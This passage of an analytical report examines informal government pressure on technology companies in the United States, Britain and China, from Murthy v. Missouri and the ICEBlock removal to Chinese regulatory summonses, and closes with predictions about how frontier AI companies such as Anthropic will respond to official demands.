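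In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that order 6 to 3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. To have standing in federal court, plaintiffs must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would repair. The majority required proof that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed a plaintiff's posts on that topic.

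Most of the plaintiffs could not connect the platforms' restrictions to government pressure. Three doctors complained about restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on White House messages to Facebook. The states cited a Louisiana legislator's post without saying when Facebook had acted on it. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed the FBI for a restriction that Twitter had imposed under its rule against posting intimate images without consent. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest, but Facebook had begun restricting her before nearly all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC.

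Hines would have lost even with better evidence about the past, because she wanted an order against future pressure. She had to show that officials were likely to press Facebook about her again, and their contacts with the company had mostly subsided by the time she sued in 2022.

The platforms could have supplied the missing proof, as Silverstein did for the publishers, but a large company seldom has reason to help because it usually wants something else from the same government. In his dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, Justice Alito (2024) cited an internal message by Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, who thought it unwise to resist over vaccine posts when the company had "bigger fish" to fry with the administration, such as a dispute with Europe over moving data. Two months after the ruling, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, gave each side some support in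 a letter to a House committee. He wrote that officials had repeatedly pressured his staff and that the pressure was wrong, but that the decisions to remove posts had been the company's own.

The majority was probably right about most of these plaintiffs. They had received extensive documents before the ruling, and the Court held that many of the trial judge's factual findings were clearly wrong. But the rule makes broad pressure harder to challenge than narrow pressure. An official who asks a platform to delete one named person's post leaves evidence that the person can use. If the official instead presses the platform to tighten its policy for everyone, thousands of people may lose posts, and none of them can easily show that the official caused it. Sperry (2024) concluded in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that the decision had made hidden censorship much harder to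 fight in court.

### Apple and ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. Apple approved it in April 2025. On September 24 a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and two detainees died. On October 2 Apple removed the app. "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app," Attorney General Pam Bondi announced, adding that Apple had done so. The *Amended Complaint* (2026) that the developer, Joshua Aaron, filed against the government opens with her statement.

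Apple said that law enforcement had given it information about safety risks. Sellers (2026) reports in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* that the company gave much the same account a year later and acknowledged that the Trump administration had raised some of the concerns. Apple had made similar decisions before. Tsai (2025) points out in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that Apple does not allow apps that crowdsource the locations of drink-driving checkpoints, and that it removed a map of police movements during the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The government has similarly argued against Aaron's suit that Apple followed its own incentives.

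The safety explanation is less convincing for Eyes Up, which Apple removed at about the same time. Eyes Up archived videos of immigration operations and did not show officers' current locations, as Novaknown's *Apple’s ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026) explains. Apple may have removed everything that resembled ICEBlock, since a cautious company does more than officials asked for when it cannot tell what else they would object to.

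The makers of Eyes Up sued together with Kassandra Rosado, who ran a Facebook group for ICE sightings around Chicago. Facebook had taken the group down after the Justice Department contacted it. In April 2026 a federal judge found that officials had probably coerced Apple and Facebook, according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026). Unlike the *Murthy* plaintiffs, these plaintiffs could show that the department had publicly taken credit for removals within hours. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reported that the government settled in November. The judge's finding was preliminary, so no court has finally decided whether the demands were illegal. Aaron's separate suit was still open in June 2026.

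If Bondi had kept quiet, the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case. Officials who want to avoid lawsuits can therefore make the same demand in private without boasting about it.

### The FCC chairman and Jimmy Kimmel

In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made a remark on his ABC show about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, said in a podcast interview on September 17 that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". He said the companies would either act on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the F.C.C. ahead". Within hours Nexstar, which owns many of the local stations that carry ABC, said it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar was waiting for the FCC to approve its $6.2 billion purchase of another station owner.

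Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, compared Carr's words to those of a mafioso who admires a bar and hints that something might happen to it. Carr denies making a threat and has blamed Kimmel's ratings. Kimmel returned on September 23, after protests and cancelled subscriptions to the streaming services of Disney, ABC's owner. Nexstar and Sinclair, another large station group, brought him back three days later.

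The table applies the four factors to ICEBlock and to Kimmel's suspension.

| Factor | Apple and ICEBlock | ABC and Kimmel |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Bondi described the contact as "demanding" removal | "The easy way or the hard way" |
| Power over the company | The Justice Department was already suing Apple as a monopolist | The FCC licenses stations and was reviewing Nexstar's purchase |
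| Whether the company saw a threat | Apple cited safety information | Disney cited a tense moment for the country, and Nexstar denied any contact with the FCC |
| Consequences mentioned | None in Bondi's statement | More work for the FCC |

Carr's remarks easily meet three factors, so they look more like coercion than Bondi's demand does. It is less certain that they caused the suspension, because some station owners and many viewers were already angry. Apple had approved ICEBlock six months earlier and almost certainly removed it because officials asked, but it is unclear whether Apple felt threatened or persuaded. A plaintiff has to prove both coercion and causation, and each case has good evidence of only one.

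The factors also help least when the government has the most power over a company. Almost every federal request to a large technology company comes from a government with power over it, so the second factor rarely separates one case from another. The third depends on what the company is willing to say, and a frightened company may prefer to claim that it agreed with the request. The factors don't help much with true warnings either. An official who firmly tells a platform that hosting certain files is a crime has mentioned consequences, but may only be explaining the law.

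### British defence notices

Britain has a formal system for advising editors on what not to publish. Since 1912 a committee of officials and journalists has issued this advice, now in the form of Defence and Security Media Advisory notices, still widely known as D-notices. Five standing notices, published online, cover military operations, weapons, special forces and intelligence work, sensitive sites, and staff who could be in danger if they were named. Editors unsure about a story can call the committee's secretary for confidential advice, and the secretary can also write to editors about a particular event.

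Editors may ignore a notice without committing an offence, though the Official Secrets Act still applies to what they publish. A notice is easier to judge than a phone call from a minister because compliance is voluntary, the subjects it covers are public knowledge, and the media help to run the committee.

The system stays voluntary partly because ministers have other tools. The day after the first PRISM stories appeared in June 2013, the secretary asked editors to avoid further revelations that might harm national security. The *Guardian* kept publishing. Officials then threatened legal action to stop it from using the leaked files, and on July 20 its staff destroyed the computers that held them while GCHQ technicians watched. The newspaper had copies abroad and continued reporting from New York. The Home Office sought access to Apple's encrypted data through a secret notice that Apple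 had to obey.

Such notices would also be hard to adapt to social media, because they depend on an editor who decides before publication, and platforms mostly act on posts that are already public. The published list of subjects is a more useful part of Britain's example. An American agency could similarly announce what it will and will not ask platforms to remove.

### Warning, arguing and hiding

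The main defence of informal requests is that officials need to warn companies and argue with them. If the FBI finds that a foreign intelligence service is running fake accounts, it should be able to tell the platform without going to court first. The public also has an interest in hearing officials disagree with what people post. At the *Murthy* hearing, Justices Elena Kagan and Brett Kavanaugh, who had both worked in the White House, said that officials routinely complain to journalists about their stories. Even supporters of tighter rules accept that officials need this freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) describes officials as free to speak, persuade and enforce the law, as long as they do not threaten.

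This defence is strong for requests that officials would be willing to make openly, but weaker for secret ones. A person whose post disappears normally learns only that the platform applied its rules, and so cannot answer the official's argument or correct a mistake. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms to expect stolen or forged material from foreign spies. Several platforms then suppressed a newspaper's report about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, believing that Russia was behind it, but the laptop was genuine. Courts would have no remedy for such a mistake, because a sincere warning is not coercion.

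### Settlements and the JAWBONE Act

The *Murthy* case ended in a settlement in March 2026, after the Trump administration took over as defendant. For ten years, three agencies may not threaten five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' lawful posts. The *Consent Decree*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, gives no one else any rights. If an agency violates the terms, it has at least 15 business days to fix the violation before the plaintiffs can return to court. The judge can then only order officials to withdraw what they said. Agencies may still tell platforms that a post is false, and they do not have to disclose these contacts publicly.

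DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, argues that the government wanted to lose because President Trump had already accused his predecessor of censorship. DiResta has a stake, since critics accused her former research group at Stanford of taking part in the alleged censorship. But the text of the decrees supports her main point, because it expressly disclaims any admission.

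The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a bill by Cruz and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden, would go much further. It would make it illegal for federal officials to coerce, or try to coerce, broadcasters, online platforms or AI providers into changing or removing lawful speech. Judges would weigh eight factors, including versions of three of the four older ones. The new factors include whether the message was private, whether the official said it had no legal force, and whether the company went against its own policies. The last of these would have helped the makers of ICEBlock, because Apple had already approved the app. People whose speech officials had targeted could sue for damages.

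Two provisions address the problem of proof. When the government asks a judge to dismiss a suit early, the judge could first give the plaintiff 30 days to obtain evidence, with one extension. At least every 120 days, agencies would also have to report their contacts with companies about content, and a public website would carry a summary of each contact and of any removal the agency requested. The Cato Institute would prefer that the messages themselves be published. That would be better for plaintiffs, since tone and wording are among the factors and an agency's summary of its own email is likely to leave them out.

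Congress cannot remove the standing requirement, because it comes from the Constitution. Even under the bill, a plaintiff would have to show a real injury that officials caused. The website would help mostly by letting people learn that a request had existed.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 to 10 on September 16, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The bill exempts officials who are enforcing a federal law, but few federal laws cover what an AI model may say. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that an Energy Department employee could therefore be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment. Cruz disagreed but promised to work on the issue.

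The bill forbids coercion, and a plain request is not coercion, so Cantwell's example is less alarming than it sounds. But the bill defines coercion to include implying that something unfavourable might happen, and an AI company that remembers the export order against Anthropic could read that implication into almost any request. Officials could reduce this risk by stating that the company is free to refuse, which is one of the eight factors.

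A different bill, from Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, would penalize the companies. A platform that removed content because of a government message would lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts, unless the message served a legitimate law enforcement or national security purpose. In the bargaining model, this raises the cost of complying (C + qD), so platforms would refuse more often. The bill would also punish a company for giving in to a threat, but not the official who made it.

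The disclosure rules in the Cruz and Wyden bill apply only to requests about expression and exclude classified information. If an agency asked a company for its customers' messages, as the Army asked the telegraph companies in 1945, the request would not appear on the website.

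## How China directs its technology companies

Unlike American officials, who usually make informal requests in private, Chinese regulators often announce theirs and name the companies. They also have quieter methods, including small shareholdings, Communist Party committees inside firms, and unpublished guidance that outsiders mostly learn about from anonymous sources.

### The regulatory summons

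In a *yuetan*, roughly "an arranged talk", officials call in a company's executives, tell them what is wrong and state what must change. The meeting is not a penalty, but one may follow. Internet regulators may hold such meetings before deciding on a punishment, according to a summary of the rules by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017).

Some summonses are specific. In February 2026 Beijing's market regulator summoned 12 companies that sell train tickets online. According to TechNode's *China tightens oversight of online ticket platforms, targets paid priority purchase claims* (2026), it told them to stop hinting that customers could pay for priority, correct their advertising of "speed-up packages", and display prices clearly.

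Other summonses are vague. Kim reported in *China summons 25 big tech firms including Alibaba and Tencent* that the industry ministry assembled 25 large internet companies in July 2021 and told them to find and correct their own mistakes. Executives who don't know which practice the ministry dislikes have reason to change anything it might object to, so a vague demand can lead a company to change more than a precise one would.

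Individual employees can also face consequences. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned the news app Toutiao, owned by ByteDance, and Alibaba's browser company UCWeb over content. The penalties included "strict disciplinary actions against responsible personnel", according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba’s Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025). A manager who expects to be disciplined may give in even when the company could withstand a dispute.

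### One-percent shares and party committees

Special management shares, the Chinese version of the golden share, give a state-backed fund about 1 percent of a company's operating unit in China. Sayari (2026), which sells data on company ownership, says they were meant to let media companies raise private and foreign money while the government kept its influence. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to demand a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

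In April 2021 a state-backed fund paid 2 million yuan, about $300,000, for 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit and appointed one of its three directors. An ordinary investor could not have bought a stake in such a valuable business at that price. In January 2023 a fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. People familiar with the deal told the *Financial Times* that the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service and browser. The subsidiary's new director has the same name as a mid-level CAC official.

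What officials do with these shares is less clear. Angela Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, told Global Finance in *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina let the government appoint a director and veto important decisions. Yu, Liu and Disis noted that nobody knew how officials would use such rights, and that analysts thought the stakes might also help officials get data. The US Steel golden share, by comparison, came with a public list of vetoes. One director out of three cannot outvote the others, so without a veto the government probably benefits mainly by learning of a company's plans early.

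The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organization wherever three or more party members work, and company law requires firms to support that organization's activities. By the party's own count, 73 percent of private companies had one in 2017. The party committee decides major questions in state-owned companies but has a weaker formal role in private ones, where its main duties are to carry out party policy and see that the firm obeys the law.

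Party committees inside companies matter more when a company is in trouble. In April 2018 regulators shut down a ByteDance joke-sharing app. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly, promised to strengthen the party's work inside the company, and said he would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. But the shutdown is enough to explain his promises, and there is little public evidence of a party committee changing a private company's product on its own.

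### Ant Group and Alibaba

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. In the autumn of 2020 it was about to raise more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On October 24 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech accusing Chinese regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops.

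On November 2 four financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day they published a draft rule requiring online lenders to put up at least 30 percent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The exchange cited both the summons and the changing rules as reasons Ant might no longer qualify.

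Regulators had reason for concern because Ant kept only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged, so banks and other investors bore nearly all the losses if borrowers did not repay. Investors were also about to buy shares in a business that the draft rule would make much less profitable. But the securities regulator had given final approval two weeks earlier, when all this was already known, which suggests that the speech affected the timing. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed officials, reported that President Xi Jinping personally decided to halt the sale. The government has not confirmed this.

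The campaign then spread to the rest of the industry. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for forcing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. Alibaba accepted the fine and thanked the regulators. Three days after the fine, officials called 34 internet companies to a meeting and gave them a month to correct their conduct, according to Asia Economy's *Chinese Government Tightens Regulations on Internet Companies*.

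Alibaba's shares rose more than 6 percent in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the fine, because investors had feared worse. But its market value fell from about $860 billion in October 2020 to about $170 billion two years later, a loss roughly 250 times the fine. Estimates of the combined loss for Chinese technology companies start at about $1 trillion. The campaign did not cause all of these losses, since Alibaba also faced new competitors, pandemic lockdowns and rising American interest rates. Still, the fall suggests that uncertainty about what officials might do next cost shareholders far more than any penalty they imposed.

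Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months, and in January 2023 he gave up control of Ant. A share buyback that year valued Ant at about $79 billion, a quarter of its expected value in 2020. Ma has since recovered some standing. He sat in the front row at Xi's meeting with business leaders in February 2025.

### Unpublished guidance on listings and chips

Officials may also tell a company what they want without publishing anything. Before the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021, the CAC urged it to wait, according to unnamed sources quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*. Didi went ahead, and within days the CAC opened a security review, stopped Didi from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022, paid a fine of about $1.2 billion, and could not sign up new users again until January 2023.

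The guidance on American chips has been less consistent. In August 2025, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work. In January 2026, officials summoned technology companies to meetings and, without giving reasons, told them not to buy the more powerful H200. Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* quoted one person briefed on the matter, who called the wording so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

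Later that month, while Nvidia's chief executive was visiting, China approved orders for about 400,000 H200s from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to sources cited by HotHardware (*China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*). But companies that the United States had cleared to buy the chips then held off on buying them after new guidance (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). By July, Chinese officials were reportedly planning to allow fewer than 200,000, and only for training models on public data (Trivium China, *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms*, 2026).

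ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by August. Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (2026) adds that officials wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without import approval in November, and Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them to China.

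Nearly all of this account rests on anonymous sources. Kress spoke on the record but did not explain the halt. She reported that Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. American licences would have let ten companies buy 75,000 H200s each, for a total of about $20 billion at the reported price of $27,000 per chip. Chinese companies had ordered more than that, so guidance from their own government probably explains most of the gap between actual sales and what the licences allowed.

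### Travel limits and the Manus deal

In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg's sources said the requirement had been extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

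Part of this policy is now public. Rules in force since September 15 let officials stop people from leaving China if they are suspected of breaking export or technology sales rules in a way that could endanger the country's industry or technology (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). The reported approval system goes further because it covers people who are not suspected of anything.

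Chinese officials appear to have used a travel ban to help undo Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. In March 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. The *Financial Times* reported that officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The report had three sources, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The foreign ministry said it had no information about a ban, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

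On April 27 the NDRC prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-line statement that gave no reasons and did not name Meta (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). Meta replied that the deal had complied with the law. In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data created since Meta bought it (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

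Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains why Manus's move to Singapore did not help. Chinese reviewers look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, and Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks they saw the move as an attempt to avoid regulation. That accounts for the legal decision but does not fully explain why Meta, a California company, and Manus, by then a Singapore one, obeyed it. Meta had a reason to comply because it earns a lot from Chinese advertisers. If the report of the travel ban is right, the founders also had a personal reason to want the deal undone.

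### Courts, publicity and refusal

Chinese companies can sue over a fine or a lost licence, but a summons is much harder to challenge because a 2018 interpretation by China's highest court excludes non-binding official guidance from lawsuits. Decisions in China's foreign investment security reviews are final by statute, so Meta could not appeal there. American courts cannot review a president's decision to block a foreign takeover either, but in 2014 an appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts and won in one. No Chinese technology company of similar importance is known to have tried to overturn any part of the 2020–21 campaign in court.

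China and the United States are closer on publicity. Rivals and journalists can often read about a *yuetan*, or regulatory summons, the same day, whereas Americans learned of most White House emails to social media platforms only through a lawsuit. Chinese regulators benefit from publicity because one announced summons warns every company in the industry. They keep their guidance on chips and travel private, and outsiders have few ways to confirm a leak. In the United States, court filings and congressional hearings eventually confirm some leaks, though the telegraph companies' cooperation stayed secret for 30 years.

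Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and its sales kept growing. In the nearest Chinese case, Didi survived but lost its New York listing and went 18 months without new users. The larger difference is the danger to individuals. American officials have demanded that companies dismiss executives, and President Trump took away Chris Krebs's security clearance, but Krebs could resign and fight the president in public. A Chinese executive who did so could lose the freedom to travel, or worse. In the bargaining model, this adds a personal loss to L that company revenue cannot offset.

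### How complete the control is

Many scholars think Chinese control is looser than these cases suggest. In the 1980s the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described a state whose ministries and provinces must bargain with each other to get anything done. Local governments also compete for companies that bring growth and taxes. The city of Chongqing licensed Ant's main consumer lenders, which let them lend across the country long before national regulators objected.

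Zhang argues that top leaders often lack good information about the companies, partly because the firms lobby and agencies are slow to act. She says leaders therefore leave an industry alone until a crisis looms, then mobilize every agency against it at once. Merchants had complained about Alibaba's exclusive deals for years before the 2021 fine. Her account fits the campaign better than the idea that the government always knew what it wanted.

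The H200 guidance supports this view too. Officials want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they also want models that can compete with American ones, and most Chinese developers still train on Nvidia hardware. That gave ByteDance and Tencent an argument for buying H200s, and they got some, but far fewer than they had asked for and only with approval for each purchase. Companies seem to have the most room to bargain while officials disagree or have not yet decided. Once the leadership had turned against Ant's listing, neither Ma's fame nor the approvals already granted could keep it from being stopped.

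## What the record predicts for frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies resemble the telephone carriers in some ways and the cloud companies in others, so neither group's history applies to them directly. The table compares the three on the points that most affect how a company answers a request.

| | Carriers | Cloud companies | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that matter to officials | Three in 1945, a few after 2001 | Nine in PRISM | About five |
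| Dependence on licences | High (airwaves, mergers) | Low, apart from mergers | None for a release, but high for exports, chips and power |
| Revenue from government | 0.15% from the NSA's AT&T programme | 0.2% from the CIA's Amazon contract | Under 1% at Anthropic, potentially far more at xAI |
| Foreign customers and staff | Few | Many | Many |
| How long cooperation stayed hidden | 30 years, then 4 | Nearly 6 years | Hours to months in the known cases |
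| Ease of replacement | Very hard, because they own the cables | Slow, because customers must move their data | Quick for ordinary work, slow for the best model |

### Small contracts, large powers

The Pentagon's award to Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company's finances, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.956 billion, or about $184 million a day, so the full award was worth about 26 hours of sales. All of Anthropic's government contracts together bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

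Other government powers could cost Anthropic far more. The June export letter covered only its two newest models. If the letter had covered every model and Anthropic had shut them all down, the company would have lost as much money as the Pentagon award was worth in less than two days.

Anthropic also depends on companies that do business with the government. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's revenue in the first six months of 2026, about $8 billion, came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are Pentagon contractors. If they had obeyed Hegseth's February post literally and ended all commercial dealings with Anthropic, it would have lost about 160 times what the award could have paid over the same six months.

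AI companies need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and they pay for both years ahead. Fried puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion, with minimum payments it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. Some of that computing comes from SpaceX, a government contractor that also owns xAI, and either side can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. A developer with fixed bills this large can't easily wait out a long interruption, although Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The White House also boasts of speeding up permits for AI infrastructure. Officials who can speed up a permit can usually delay one too, but there is no public evidence that they have done so to punish an AI developer.

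### Most companies comply early

All three telegraph companies joined SHAMROCK within about two months of the Army's first visit, and Qwest is the only large carrier whose refusal after 2001 became public. AI companies have behaved much the same way. Of the seven whose answers to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms are public, six accepted. When officials asked OpenAI to limit its June launch, it released the model to about 20 government-approved partners. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes this as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model that way.

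Anthropic also complied early in most cases. It gave up nearly all its restrictions on military use, cut off a foreign customer when officials asked, and signed the Joint Commitment in September. It refused only two contract clauses and one request to withdraw a model.

It therefore makes more sense to predict refusals from the demand than from the company. Apple, Lavabit and Anthropic each refused a demand that would have broken a promise central to their reputation. Companies will probably put up little resistance to a request that breaks no public promise, such as one for early access to a model.

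### Officials punish a refuser and competitors take its place

Before 2026 there was little evidence for this pattern. Lavabit and Yahoo had resisted legal orders, not informal requests, and no court had tested Qwest's claim of retaliation.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is much better evidence, and competitors replaced most of what Claude did there in under four months. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only frontier model running on classified military networks in March. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*.

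Competitors did not take Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17 billion in the third quarter. It might have grown faster without the ban, but the punishment did not cripple the company. Officials also don't punish every refusal. Microsoft kept Lisa Monaco after Trump called for the company to fire her, and it suffered no known penalty. Hegseth had given Anthropic a public deadline, which probably made it harder for him to back down.

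### Cooperation stays secret until someone leaks it

The carriers and cloud companies kept their cooperation secret for years, while the public learned of the main events of 2026 almost at once. The telegraph companies could copy messages secretly, but Anthropic could not withdraw a model without millions of people noticing, so it had to explain why.

Selling shares to the public makes secrecy harder still, because American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic described the February ban and the June restrictions in its prospectus and warned that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its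 position on safety.

Officials have been better at hiding the terms of these arrangements, including the August review scheme. The Commerce Department also took down a web page about its new testing agreements soon after posting it, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Companies may have made other, undisclosed agreements. If these stay hidden as long as the earlier ones did, an agreement from 2025 would not become public until at least 2029, so it is too early to say that secrecy has become rarer.

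### Exposure leads to a law more often than to an end

Congress usually passes a law after a programme is exposed, but the law does not always preserve the programme. The Defense Department had already stopped SHAMROCK when Congress passed FISA in 1978. In 2008 Congress legalized the wiretapping that had followed September 11. In 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks, it ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records but left PRISM alone.

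Two of these four programmes survived in legal form and two ended, which is a weaker pattern than the common claim that exposing surveillance leads to its legalization. The two that survived mainly targeted foreigners, who don't vote in American elections, and the agencies valued both programmes highly.

Congress has neither legalized nor forbidden what the Commerce Department did in June 2026, but the practice has so far become more regular. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, but Anthropic's four commitments, the August scheme and the dated promises in the Joint Commitment preserved much of the influence officials had gained. The Cairo Review predicts that the Fable dispute will strengthen the case for a formal review process with clearer authority.

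### Companies then ask for protection or fixed rules

This prediction came true within weeks. In June, executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that the administration's improvised interventions were doing more damage than anything President Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, described "a coordinated push for an actual framework" through an executive order or a statute. In November the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

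The carriers asked for immunity from their customers' lawsuits, but AI companies mainly fear sudden action by the government, so they ask for predictability. In the bargaining model, the carriers wanted Congress to reduce D, the damage from exposure, while AI companies want limits on p and L, the chance and size of punishment. Congress could grant immunity without restricting any official, but a law that protected developers from sudden export orders would have to restrict the president, who would be asked to sign it.

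Some companies are afraid even to ask. One policy adviser to several leading developers told Politico that the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells" because lobbying too hard might lead to export controls. Trade associations can make the request with less risk to any one member.

### Why the record may mislead

The known cases are probably not typical. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies refuse 100 private requests and officials punish five of those refusals. Punishment leads to lawsuits and news stories, so the public learns of four of the five, but of only two of the 95 refusals that officials let go. The public record would then contain six refusals, four of them punished, for an apparent punishment rate of 67 percent when the true rate is 5 percent.

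The same bias probably makes compliance look rarer than it is, because a company that quietly agrees leaves less evidence than one that sues. Early compliance is therefore the safest of the five predictions, and punishment for refusing is the one the record is most likely to overstate.

The sample is also small. The AI evidence comes from a handful of companies, two years and one president, who quarrels with companies in public more than most presidents do. The companies watched one another, so the six that accepted the Pentagon's terms did not decide independently.

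Finally, a carrier could install a splitter once and leave it running for years, but an AI developer replaces its best model every few months, so officials have to ask again each time. With each new model, the company can refuse the request and officials can delay the release. If a developer released four covered models a year and each waited the full 30 days, it would have a finished or nearly finished model under review for 120 days of the year. The carriers' history offers little guidance on bargaining this frequent.

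### Soft nationalization or a central project

In 2024 Deric Cheng and co-authors at the research group Convergence Analysis predicted "soft nationalization", in which the American government would gradually gain control over AI companies through many levers. They listed 13 groups of levers, including reporting duties, limits on customers and releases, rules for staff, and government shareholdings. They thought an outright takeover unlikely because investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry, several of the companies were too large to buy, and American politicians generally favour private competition. They also argued that the government could get the control it needed for national security without owning the companies.

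Much of what Cheng and his co-authors forecast has happened. Since 2025 officials have limited who may use a model, restricted foreign staff and discussed taking shares, and no AI developer has changed owners. But the forecast also expected the government to avoid slowing American AI unless rival countries agreed to slow down too. In June 2026 the government forced one of the best American models offline for almost three weeks without such an agreement. Cheng and his co-authors also expected officials to act in response to security needs, but a judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Their forecast is hard to disprove, because almost any new rule or contract counts as another lever of government control.

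An essay in the Cairo Review makes a prediction that is easier to test. It predicts that the government will first seek information about new models, then a say over their release, and then classified development and military priority. A takeover would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis came. According to the essay, the government was moving from the first stage to the second in 2026. The process could speed up if a model showed plainly dangerous abilities, officials learned of a major training run too late, the military came to depend on AI, or China made a breakthrough.

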